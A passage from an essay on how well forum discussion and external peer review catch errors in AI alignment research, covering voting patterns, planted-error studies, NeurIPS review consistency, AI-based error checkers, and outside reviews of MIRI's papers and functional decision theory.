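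The response to Grace's survey is better evidence, because it shows readers criticizing a result that suited them. The survey found that machine-learning researchers take extinction seriously, which is useful to anyone worried about AI. Grace's post about it had 176 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a comment with 63 points questioned the value of such a survey. Only 15 percent of the researchers had responded, and the commenter suspected that those who weren't worried about AI hadn't opened it.

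The objection could matter a lot. Roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent. If only 20 percent of nonrespondents would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 20 = 23 percent. The commenter also credited the survey team with taking steps against this bias.

Some insiders complain that the forums reward criticism too much. One Alignment Forum author, who publishes mainly through preprints, thought the forum's discussion of foundational research consisted almost entirely of people showing that someone else's approach was all wrong, rather than building useful new ones. He thought social media dynamics favoured this, and compared the participants to crabs in a bucket. A reader agreed that there wasn't enough collaboration.

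But attacking an approach is different from checking the steps of an argument, and votes don't show which one readers have done. Votes don't reliably show whether readers believe an argument, either. Michael Cohen, whose theorem about a safe agent got 22 upvotes and one comment, later helped collect six arguments that a capable system trained to imitate humans would probably cause human extinction. Two of the people who made those arguments didn't think their own were likely to be right. Cohen and his collaborators could only suggest that some of LessWrong's "hundreds of upvoters" might think the arguments were likely to be right.

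Cohen, who also joined the Twitter argument, said nobody had treated him rudely but that he had found a complete lack of curiosity about his theorem. He suspected this was partly because people who accepted it would have to lower their estimate of the danger. Habryka replied that the paper was very dense, and that equally dense work with a gloomier message is ignored too. The 22 votes are consistent with either explanation.

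Nobody seems to have published an analysis of votes by stance, which would be needed to tell whether readers favour one side. An analyst could sort technical posts by whether they make AI look more or less dangerous, match them for length, difficulty and the author's standing, and compare the scores. Comments would be easier to study than posts, because readers vote separately on quality and agreement. If readers gave lower quality votes to comments they disagreed with, even when those comments were as careful as others, that would be direct evidence of leniency towards one side.

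The evidence so far is anecdotal. For example, Hadfield-Menell described Yudkowsky's reply to Kulveit as the top comment on the post. Kulveit corrected him, saying that before the argument on Twitter it had a score of only 1 on the Alignment Forum, which meant that a fair number of experienced users had voted it down. The score rose after he linked to it, and he guessed that most of the new votes were tribal. If so, regular readers had marked down a famous insider for a dismissive comment, and people who arrived during a fight with an outsider had rewarded him for it.

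### Harsh to outsiders and lenient to insiders

A community can be too easy on arguments whose conclusions it accepts and too hard on others, and both faults can come from the habit of checking an argument harder when its conclusion seems wrong. The habit is reasonable up to a point, because arguments for unlikely claims are more often unsound. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone posts an unsound argument for any given claim, and, if the claim is true, a 10 percent chance that someone posts a sound one. Among claims that are 90 percent likely to be true, 9 of every 19 arguments will be sound, or 47 percent. Among claims that are 10 percent likely to be true, only 1 in 11 will be, or 9 percent.

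A busy reader therefore has reason to start with the surprising claims. But more than half of the arguments for the likely claims are unsound too. If readers check only the surprising claims, every error they miss will support what the community already thinks. As a group, they will be hostile to a newcomer with an unpopular thesis and friendly to a regular with a popular one, even if no individual reader is unfair.

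The habit becomes harder to correct when a belief is very strong. In a LessWrong discussion of tribal thinking among alignment researchers, one commenter thought *trapped priors* were the bigger problem. These are beliefs so firm that they shape how a person interprets new evidence, so the evidence can't weaken them. People with no group loyalty could have them too.

An experiment could test whether forum readers miss errors out of sympathy or because they share the same training. Researchers could write two versions of a post with the same faulty step, one concluding that a safety method works and the other that it fails, and show each to different forum readers. If readers catch the fault much more often in the version that says the method fails, they are lenient towards the conclusion they prefer. If they miss it equally often in both, while economists or statisticians catch it, they lack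 the knowledge to spot it.

Moderators do restrain some of the hostility. After someone wrote on the Alignment Forum that people who argued by analogy might be too stupid to build anything dangerous, a moderator restricted the comment to LessWrong. The moderator wanted the forum to be useful to everyone relevant to alignment, but noted that pointing out a foundational obstacle can look much like low-effort criticism. Removing everything that looks low-effort would therefore remove some sound objections too.

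Outsiders have also had their own reasons for keeping their distance. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Habryka called publishing on existential risk in academia before 2022 "absolute hell". Hadfield-Menell said that the wider machine-learning community had engaged shallowly with his work because he took Yudkowsky, Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seriously.

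Hostility to outsiders, whoever started it, is relevant to the best-supported version of premise 3, which is that forum readers often object, sometimes savagely, but most of them learned the subject in much the same place. Hadfield-Menell had different training and would have been a useful critic of other people's posts. He decided as a student not to write any comments, and he said the experience affects whether he recommends that his own students engage with LessWrong at all.

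## What commenters catch and what reviewers catch

The forums have lost some well-trained critics, Hadfield-Menell among them, but alignment posts still attract plenty of criticism from the people who remain. Premise 4 of the rigor objection says that this comment critique doesn't replace external review. Whether that is true depends on what review is for. A good referee does five separate jobs:

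1. finding errors
2. placing the work against prior art
3. trimming claims that go beyond the evidence
4. certifying the work to outsiders who can't check it
5. obliging the author to answer

### Which jobs comments can do

Comments can find errors, though how often depends on who reads the post. They may have an advantage with prior art, because checking a proof takes hours but a reader who already knows a theorem can recognise it in seconds, even while skimming. A commenter noticed the citation missing from the causal scrubbing post this way. A conference paper has only a few assigned readers, and the ICLR reviewers of contrast-consistent search accepted it without a discussion of probes. But a journal editor can look for someone who knows the older result, while a forum author has to hope that such a person visits the site.

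Commenters can also ask an author to weaken a claim, and authors often agree. Wentworth conceded in a comment that he had been overexcited when he called a claim "basically proven", but people who read only the original post won't see that. A referee can refuse to recommend a paper until its author changes the text. Referees don't always do this, and the abstract of Turner's NeurIPS paper kept a framing that he later rejected.

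Comments do very little to assure outsiders that work is sound, because a civil servant who can't follow a proof can't follow an argument about it either. Journal acceptance is a crude signal, but people can use it without understanding the paper. Specialists benefit from other people's checking too. Rohin Shah wrote that he finds it far easier to decide how much a result should change his mind when someone else has checked the details and pointed out where the evidence is weaker than it looks.

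Whether an author responds to criticism on a forum depends on how many people see it. An author who ignores a commenter risks embarrassment, but not the rejection that can follow from ignoring a referee. A critique with hundreds of votes may be enough to get a reply, but a correct comment with two votes is easy to ignore.

### How many readers it takes

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the number of readers affects the chance of catching an error. Suppose a paper contains one serious error, and an assigned reviewer who reads it carefully has a 30 percent chance of spotting it. Three reviewers all miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34, so at least one finds it 66 percent of the time. A forum reader who knows the subject but is reading out of interest might have a 10 percent chance. With two such readers, at least one finds the error only 19 percent of the time.

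| Readers | Chance that each spots the error | Chance that anyone does, if independent | Chance that anyone does, if half of all errors lie in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 assigned reviewers | 30% | 66% | 47% |
| 2 forum readers | 10% | 19% | 18% |
| 10 forum readers | 10% | 65% | 45% |
| 20 forum readers | 10% | 88% | 49% |

Ten competent forum readers therefore do about as well as three reviewers. You can't tell from a post's view count which row it belongs in, because 5,000 views might include two competent readers or twenty.

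Forum attention is also uneven. Suppose 100 posts each contain an error, competent people read posts 200 times, and each reading has a 10% chance of catching the error. If every post gets two readers, they find about 19 of the errors. If ten popular posts get twenty readers each and the rest get none, they find about nine. But those nine matter more, since errors in popular posts mislead more people.

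A reader who notices an error helps others only by reporting it. If only half of those who notice it write a comment, the chance that twenty readers expose it drops from 88 to 64 percent. A referee, unlike a forum reader, has to write something. Shah said he gives authors feedback on their papers privately, and that making it public might take ten times as much work because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

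The last column of the table drops the assumption that readers miss errors independently. In this scenario, half of all errors are invisible to everyone in the group, and each reader is twice as likely to catch the rest, so each reader's average chance stays the same. Twenty more readers of the same kind would raise the figure only from 49 percent to just under 50, while a single outsider with an independent 10 percent chance would raise it to 54. Assigned reviewers have the same limit if the editor picks them from the author's community.

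### What reviewers find when researchers plant errors

Researchers have tested reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate mistakes. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, studied 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent all of them the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors on the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 on the second and third. A reviewer's chance of finding a given major error was therefore between 29 and 33 percent, close to the 30 percent in the model.

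Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

But the model's 66 percent is probably too high for three reviewers, because some errors are much easier to spot than others. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial allots patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with less than 40 percent of the others. Suppose a reviewer has a 70 percent chance of spotting each of three conspicuous errors and a 10 percent chance of spotting each of six obscure ones. The average is still 30 percent, but three reviewers together would find only about half of the nine errors, because they tend to find the same ones.

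The trial could also understate what reviewers can do, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has good reason to recommend rejection and stop looking for the other seven. Dropout could have the opposite effect. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article about peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, so as many as 31 percent dropped out. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than usual.

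Alignment theory mostly lacks the standard designs and well-known faults of medical trials. Nihar Shah, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who studies peer review (no relation to Rohin Shah, whose argument appears above), tested reviewers in a field closer to alignment and described the experiment in a talk for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). With the agreement of a leading AI conference's program chairs, he and his collaborators wrote a paper and made three versions, each with one major error in something the paper claimed as a key contribution. They put the errors in the main text, where reviewers could not miss them by skipping an appendix, and collected 79 reviews. He warned that the test might not generalise, as it used variants of a single paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, cites his survey of such experiments for the conclusion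 that expert reviewers may miss major errors and still recommend acceptance.

### Whether a second committee would agree

Acceptance can certify a paper to outsiders only if it depends more on the paper than on who reviewed it. NeurIPS has tested this twice. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review the same 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 percent. One accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but they had only 22 in common, so each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

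The second committee accepted 50 percent of the first committee's choices, which is still better than chance. If it had picked its 43 papers from the 166 at random, the overlap would have been about 26 percent. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Their two committees disagreed on about 23 percent, and the chairs estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again.

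Cortes and Lawrence later reanalyzed the 2014 data and concluded that the review process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. In 2025, speakers at the NeurIPS session still used Cortes and Lawrence's chart of the two committees' average scores to show how little independent committees agree.

These results weaken premise 4 less than they seem to. A conference with limited space has to reject many sound papers, and much of the disagreement may be about which sound papers are interesting. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is among the best, but it could be stronger evidence that the paper isn't hopeless. Forums don't reject bad posts, so an outsider who relies on forum writing gets neither kind of evidence.

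Certification also requires that reviewers be who they say they are. Nihar Shah and his collaborators found 94 fake reviewer profiles with verified email addresses from reputable universities. People create such profiles so they can review their own papers or their friends'.

### Errors that survive review

Planted errors show only what individual reviewers miss. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looked for mistakes that had passed the whole review process. It used a checker built from GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, to examine 2,500 papers published by ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). One copy of the model looked for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as faulty derivations, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. A second copy discarded false alarms and flagged mistakes that could change a result or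 mislead a typical reader. Both ignored matters of judgement such as novelty.

The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 percent of the papers. Most were minor, such as a typo in an equation or a reference to the wrong figure. But 24 percent of the ICLR papers, 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 36 percent of the TMLR papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake. The NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because the count also rose when the checker checked only the first ten pages.

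TMLR's figure is surprising because the journal asks its reviewers to judge mainly whether the evidence supports the claims, and to care less about importance than conference reviewers do. But its papers may differ in length or amount of mathematics, so the figure doesn't show that its reviewers are worse.

Some of the mistakes were serious. An ICLR 2020 paper on control theory used a bound that required dividing one probability distribution by another in a case where the ratio doesn't exist, which invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. An ICLR 2021 paper claimed that a certain kind of neural network always gives different graphs different outputs. A researcher checking the result found a counterexample with two graphs, each made of two unconnected points, labeled 0 and 2 in the first graph and 1 and 3 in the second. A layer that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 turns each graph's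 numbers into the other's. The network pools the numbers from before and after the layer, so it gets 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs.

To test the checker, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.6, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because natural errors may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, and the people who reviewed the reported mistakes had also built the checker.

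Reviewers also miss fabricated references. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, reported about 100 of them in around 50 of the more than 4,800 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. That is only about 1 percent of the papers, but a reviewer who had looked up the references would have caught them.

Bianchi and colleagues sampled only published papers, so their study can't show how many mistakes reviewers removed, or whether forum posts contain more. The checker costs less than 50 cents a paper, so running it on a thousand alignment posts would cost under $500. Confirming the results by hand would cost much more. The checker would also have little to check in many conceptual posts, because it looks for errors with a definite answer.

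### When anyone may comment

The best-known trial of open comments took place outside AI. For four months in 2006, the journal *Nature* invited authors to put their submissions online for public comment while the usual reviewers read them. Authors agreed for only 71 of 1,369 papers. Of those, 33 received no comments. The other 38 received 92 technical comments, 49 of them on eight papers. The editors said that no comment had influenced a decision to publish.

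The uneven attention probably carries over to LessWrong, but the low number of comments may not, because people go there to argue, whereas the scientists who read *Nature* had no habit of commenting on manuscripts in public. One LessWrong user thought that academic reviewers assess both whether the work is worth doing and whether its details hold up, while forum discussions do a lot of the first and not much of the second.

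In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, asked users to suggest Alignment Forum posts and wrote detailed reviews, partly to find out what a useful review of such work would look like. Their first review covered a thought experiment about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. They published only a few reviews, so the project is better evidence of how much effort reviewing takes than of how many errors it would catch.

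About two years later, LessWrong users discussed whether alignment research needed a more formal review process. Rohin Shah had often complained that much of this research was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he doubted that review would help, because the reviewers would have to reason better than the authors. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about which research is worth doing. He thought forum comments weren't very good at engaging with specifics, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper.

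Another user replied that reviewers can help without making fewer mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. Shah agreed that he had overstated his point, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems. The reply is right in principle, and that is why one outsider adds more than twenty insiders in the model. But Shah was predicting who would volunteer, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner's 2023 review of natural abstractions went deeper than most referees would, but they chose the subject themselves, and most authors can't count on three people volunteering to check their work.

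A LessWrong moderator argued that people who complain about bad reasoning presumably think they could do better, at least on topics they know. Shah answered that he had written several technical reviews in the previous six months, mostly replies to particular people whose views he knew, and guessed that they were worth little to anyone else. The moderator also said that detailed reviews are probably most useful soon after publication, while judgements about importance are better made after two years. The yearly Review is suited to judging importance, but it covers few posts.

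Forum authors also get criticism in private. The moderator noted that colleagues sometimes go through a post in a shared document before it appears. Some researchers think this is enough, but one user who was considering starting an alignment journal disagreed. The user argued that authors ask for too little criticism from people who don't already think like them, because it is the most uncomfortable kind, and that too few people offer careful criticism, because it is hard work. The user also said alignment researchers avoid existing venues because replies take months, few reviewers know the field, and reviewers often complain about things that don't matter.

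### Eleven weeks late: the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. More than 100 people had given feedback on the scenario, which appeared on a dedicated website with a separate forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers. In June a physicist who writes as titotal, and who was sceptical of such short timelines, went through the forecast's code as well as its text and posted a long critique on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

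One of his main targets was an assumption about how fast AI systems progress to longer tasks. Researchers measure this by a system's *time horizon*, which is how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. One version of the forecast, which carried substantial weight, assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only 50 months in total, so the forecast horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date.

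The starting point then hardly matters. Suppose AI systems need a horizon of 10,000 minutes, about a month of work. The table uses the simplified figures above to compare starting from 15 minutes with starting from 1 second.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 5 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 47 months | 31 months |
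| 1 second | 19.2 | 96 months | 43 months |

Starting with systems 900 times less capable delays their forecast arrival by four years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only one year if each doubling is faster than the last. A forecast that depends so little on how good present systems are mostly follows from the assumed curve. Titotal thought the curve needed more justification. He also complained that a graph the forecasters had shared showed a curve their model hadn't produced.

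Eli Lifland, who had worked on the forecast, thanked titotal, conceded several points and revised the model and its description, though he didn't think the problems undermined the overall picture. At the end of 2025 the project replaced the model with a new one, which forecast full automation of programming about three years later than the old one. The authors attributed most of this change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, so titotal's critique explains at most part of the change.

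Titotal, an unusually patient outsider, found the errors, and the authors replied in public, changed their work and trimmed their claims. But his critique came eleven weeks after publication, when many people had already read the scenario. A referee would have come earlier but might well have read the text without running the code, which Titotal could run only because the authors had published it.

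### AI tools that look for errors

Language models could check every post, including those that no competent person reads. How much this helps depends on how many errors they find and how many false alarms people have to investigate.

Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 60 percent of planted errors overall and 67 percent of those in mathematics, the category that matters most for alignment theory. The results in *FLAWS* are less encouraging. Xi and colleagues had language models insert 713 errors into papers accepted at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. Each error invalidated one of the paper's main claims, and they filtered out trivial changes. They then asked five other models, or fresh copies of the same ones, to list the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5 did best. It included the right passage in its first ten guesses for 39 percent of the errors and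 in its first three for 19 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 20 percent with ten guesses.

Bianchi and colleagues' test included easy errors, such as wrong citations and typos in formulas, while Xi and colleagues wanted errors that break a claim without standing out. A forum author who gets a clean report from a checker can therefore be fairly confident about the arithmetic but much less confident about the argument. When a checker makes ten guesses, a person also has to read ten passages, most of which don't contain the planted error. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

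The prompt also affects how well a model finds errors. Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah found that GPT-4 was poor at spotting flaws when they asked it to review a paper but better when they asked it to look for errors. A 2026 Alignment Journal overview of review software describes a larger test by the organisers of the AAAI conference on AI, who planted errors in 120 accepted papers to make 783 altered versions. The share of errors found was 21 percentage points higher with a system that checked each paper in several stages, one for each kind of problem, than with a single prompt.

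AAAI also used its system on real submissions. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for the 2026 conference got one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest gap in identifying technical errors. But 49 percent of reviewers said the AI had missed things that people would catch, and only 14 percent said it had changed their evaluation. Its most common faults were weak judgement of novelty and significance, and too much attention to minor points. These systems can therefore take over much of the work of finding technical errors, but they seem less reliable at placing a paper against prior art.

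Ratings like these call for caution, because people don't rate reviews only on their content. Nihar Shah and his collaborators padded real reviews with useless text, such as a copy of the paper's abstract. Other researchers rated the padded versions 4.29 out of 7 on average, against 3.73 for the originals. AAAI's respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, but the length may also have made the reviews look more thorough.

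Software can also check reviews. For its 2025 conference, ICLR ran a randomised trial in which an AI system privately sent some reviewers suggestions for making their reviews clearer and more specific. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons machine-learning researchers preferred the revised review 89 percent of the time. Authors and reviewers also wrote longer replies to each other. But the suggestions did not significantly change which papers the conference accepted.

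Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu suggest a more ambitious way to oblige authors to answer criticism. An author and a reviewer who disagree would each try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. They reason that following an argument between two sides is much easier than writing a review from scratch. A forum could use such an arbitrator for threads that end with nobody persuaded. The proposal has very little evidence behind it so far, chiefly experiments on one real rejection from ICLR 2025. The Alignment Journal expects it to work better for factual disputes than for questions of importance.

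The journal's developers know of no independent, systematic comparison of the commercial reviewing services with each other or with human reviewers. They plan to use software first to catch problems that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, before the paper goes to reviewers. They may also buy specialised AI reports, at about $30 each, but would show them to reviewers only after the reviewers had submitted their own. Reviewers who read the AI report first might check only the problems it raised, and so miss the same errors as the software.

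## What outside reviewers found in alignment theory

Alignment theory has had much less outside review than medicine and machine learning, the fields where the trials with planted errors were run, but a few cases are public. The most thorough began in 2016, when the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned referees to review papers by MIRI, which worked largely outside academia, before deciding on a grant. None of the papers was a forum post, so the reviews cover the theoretical work of the community around the forums, not forum writing.

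### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results that it considered particularly noteworthy. One was about computer systems that reason about their own reasoning. The other four were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check.

The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also wrote reviews. Because the advisers already knew the subject, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave the two groups different questions. It asked the outsiders whether the arguments held up, how new the results were and how hard they were to get. It asked the advisers how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda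 and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

Both groups found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought the student would do substantially more with one. They also doubted that the agenda would matter much if powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

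The funder considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but recommended $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as the largest grant it had received to date. The funder recommended a grant partly because few people seemed clearly qualified to assess the research, so its own verdict might be wrong.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how uneven the work was. The paper on self-reasoning, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best. It describes software in which a logical system can reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer believed nobody had built this before in a general-purpose logic, guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well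 written. Its weakness was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on real self-updating software.

That reviewer was also satisfied with the paper's use of earlier work, partly because one author had done some of that work. The paper had already passed review at a specialist conference in 2015.

### A gap in a proof and a disputed literature

The paper that fared worst, by Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about making predictions when the answers arrive late. A program forecasts a series of outcomes using several competing forecasters, but learns each outcome only after a delay. The authors wanted to model guessing the results of long computations before they finish.

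If the delays grow fast enough, no program can reliably keep up with the best forecaster. Suppose the *n*th outcome arrives after *e*ⁿ steps. After a million steps the program has seen only 13 outcomes, which may not be enough to show which forecaster is best. The paper therefore assumes that one of the forecasters is the best possible, given what anyone could know at the time, and aims to prove that the algorithm's losses eventually match that forecaster's.

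The first outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on. One was that the proof took a bound on the chance that a quantity exceeds a fixed threshold and applied it to a random threshold. A die, for example, has a one in six chance of showing at least 6, but if the threshold is whatever the die shows, the chance of reaching it is 1. The reviewer concluded that the paper had not established its result, but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. The second outside reviewer also found much of the argument too loose to verify.

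The first reviewer also listed nine works on learning from delayed feedback. MIRI's authors had missed some of them and misdescribed another, saying that a 2013 paper required bounded delays. According to the reviewer, that paper also covers delays that grow without limit, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the delay after *t* steps is the square root of *t*, after a million steps the program is waiting for only about 1,000 outcomes, or 0.1 percent of the total.

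The second reviewer, however, knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. If the first reviewer read the 2013 paper correctly, the second had missed it, though the funder had picked both for relevant expertise. They also disagreed about how difficult the work was. The first thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The second thought a competent graduate student would need only a day or two.

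Neither reviewer knew of an earlier paper with MIRI's result. The result allows faster-growing delays than the 2013 paper and requires a different kind of guarantee. It therefore extends earlier work rather than rediscovering it, though with missing and mistaken citations.

The third public set of reviews concerns a paper on *inductive coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares. The 10^100th decimal digit of π is already determined, so ordinary probability theory gives the claim that it is 7 a probability of 0 or 1, but a sensible person who can't compute the digit would say one in ten. The paper defines some properties that a series of improving guesses should have and gives an algorithm that has them.

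One outside reviewer thought the theorems were correct but not very interesting. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If the *n*th guess took 2^(2^*n*) steps, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about four seconds for the fifth guess and 585 years for the sixth. Someone acting on an early guess wouldn't know how close it was to the final answer. This reviewer would have asked for a comparison with work from the 1960s on how a learner can identify a language from examples. The other reviewer named a different gap, research on proof complexity that yields similar probabilities.

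An adviser also caught an overstated claim. In a blog post on the papers, Soares had written that the axioms of probability require a probability of 0 or 1 for any statement that could be deduced in principle. The adviser pointed out that this is true only for distributions that respect all the logical relations between statements, and that the paper seemed to cite work without that requirement.

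### MIRI's forecasts and its reply

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI what it expected. Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, published his forecasts and a reply to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviews: bad / middling / good | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reasoning software | 25% / 65% / 10% | Strong praise |
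| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Sound but of limited interest |
| Delayed outcomes | 35% / 57% / 8% | Gaps in the proof, little added |
| Optimal predictors, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

Soares correctly predicted that the reviewers would object to the delay paper's unusual use of online learning and wouldn't see what the problems were for. He underrated the self-reasoning paper. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

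In his reply, he conceded that the delay proof was "a bit lax". Taylor had written clarifications, and MIRI updated the online version of the paper. He didn't mention the random threshold in his reply on this point. He admitted that the notation was more unusual than necessary because the authors weren't from that subfield, and he accepted the adviser's correction about probability.

Soares defended the paper where he thought the first reviewer had missed its point. The reviewer had asked why it didn't use the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, one flip of a fair coin decides a whole run of outcomes. By the end of a run of heads, the standard method trusts the forecaster who always predicts heads, even though the next run is equally likely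 to be tails.

Soares agreed that neither the delay paper nor the inductive coherence paper was compelling on its own. He valued them because the obvious methods for each problem didn't combine, and working out why had led MIRI to a better result. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned beforehand that the techniques that eventually make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

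He may be right, but then it is hard to see what outside criticism could count against the research. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made substantial progress. If lukewarm reviews are equally likely in both cases, they give a funder no evidence about progress. But a reviewer can find a gap in a proof, such as a bound that doesn't apply, without sharing MIRI's view of the future, so such gaps can still count against the research.

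The better result was *logical induction*, the fifth item on MIRI's list. It treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market, and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. The outsiders didn't see it in 2016 because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and an Open Philanthropy staff member reviewed it after a presentation.

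A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which raised its yearly support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. One positive review is weak evidence if a funder has asked many people, and this reviewer was already interested in AI safety. But Open Philanthropy had previously failed to find anyone of that standing who was comparably excited. It said it wouldn't normally make such a grant on this evidence alone, and that its advisers' arguments, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research.

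### A referee's report on functional decision theory

In December 2018 Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote on his blog that he had refereed *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, for a philosophy journal. The paper was already public as a preprint. Schwarz had recommended major revisions. Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised the paper once, and the editors rejected it.

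Functional decision theory is easiest to understand through Newcomb's problem. A very good predictor offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, you take both, since your choice can't change what is already inside. Under functional decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your whole decision procedure, including the copy the predictor in effect consulted, so you take one box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

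Schwarz judged the paper by four ordinary standards: it should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought it met only the first. The literature he had in mind was fairly well known. In the 1980s the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to keep to a disposition that benefits you, even when a particular act it requires does not. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice is also related.

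Schwarz also objected to the argument itself. Yudkowsky and Soares supported functional decision theory with cases in which its followers end up better off. In one, a person known never to pay blackmailers is a poor target for them. Schwarz answered that a vengeful follower of causal decision theory is a poor target too, so the case doesn't favour a new theory. He then constructed a case that counts against functional decision theory. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If it advised against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so it tells you to have them. Schwarz thought this was plainly bad advice for someone who already exists.

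In a 2019 critique on LessWrong, the philosopher William MacAskill described a choice between two boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, and the right box costs $100. An almost infallible predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to choose the right box. Functional decision theory says to take the left box anyway. Its defenders reply that you should judge a policy by how its followers do across all the situations they might meet, and people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, because the predictor leaves it empty for them. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate the act or the policy. A better literature review wouldn't settle that, but it would have shown readers that philosophers had been arguing about it for decades.

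Related work has done better in philosophy journals. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends functional decision theory, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Soares wrote it with Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher. The self-reasoning paper also had a co-author from the relevant field, but two papers can't establish a pattern.

### Reviewers who expected an algorithm

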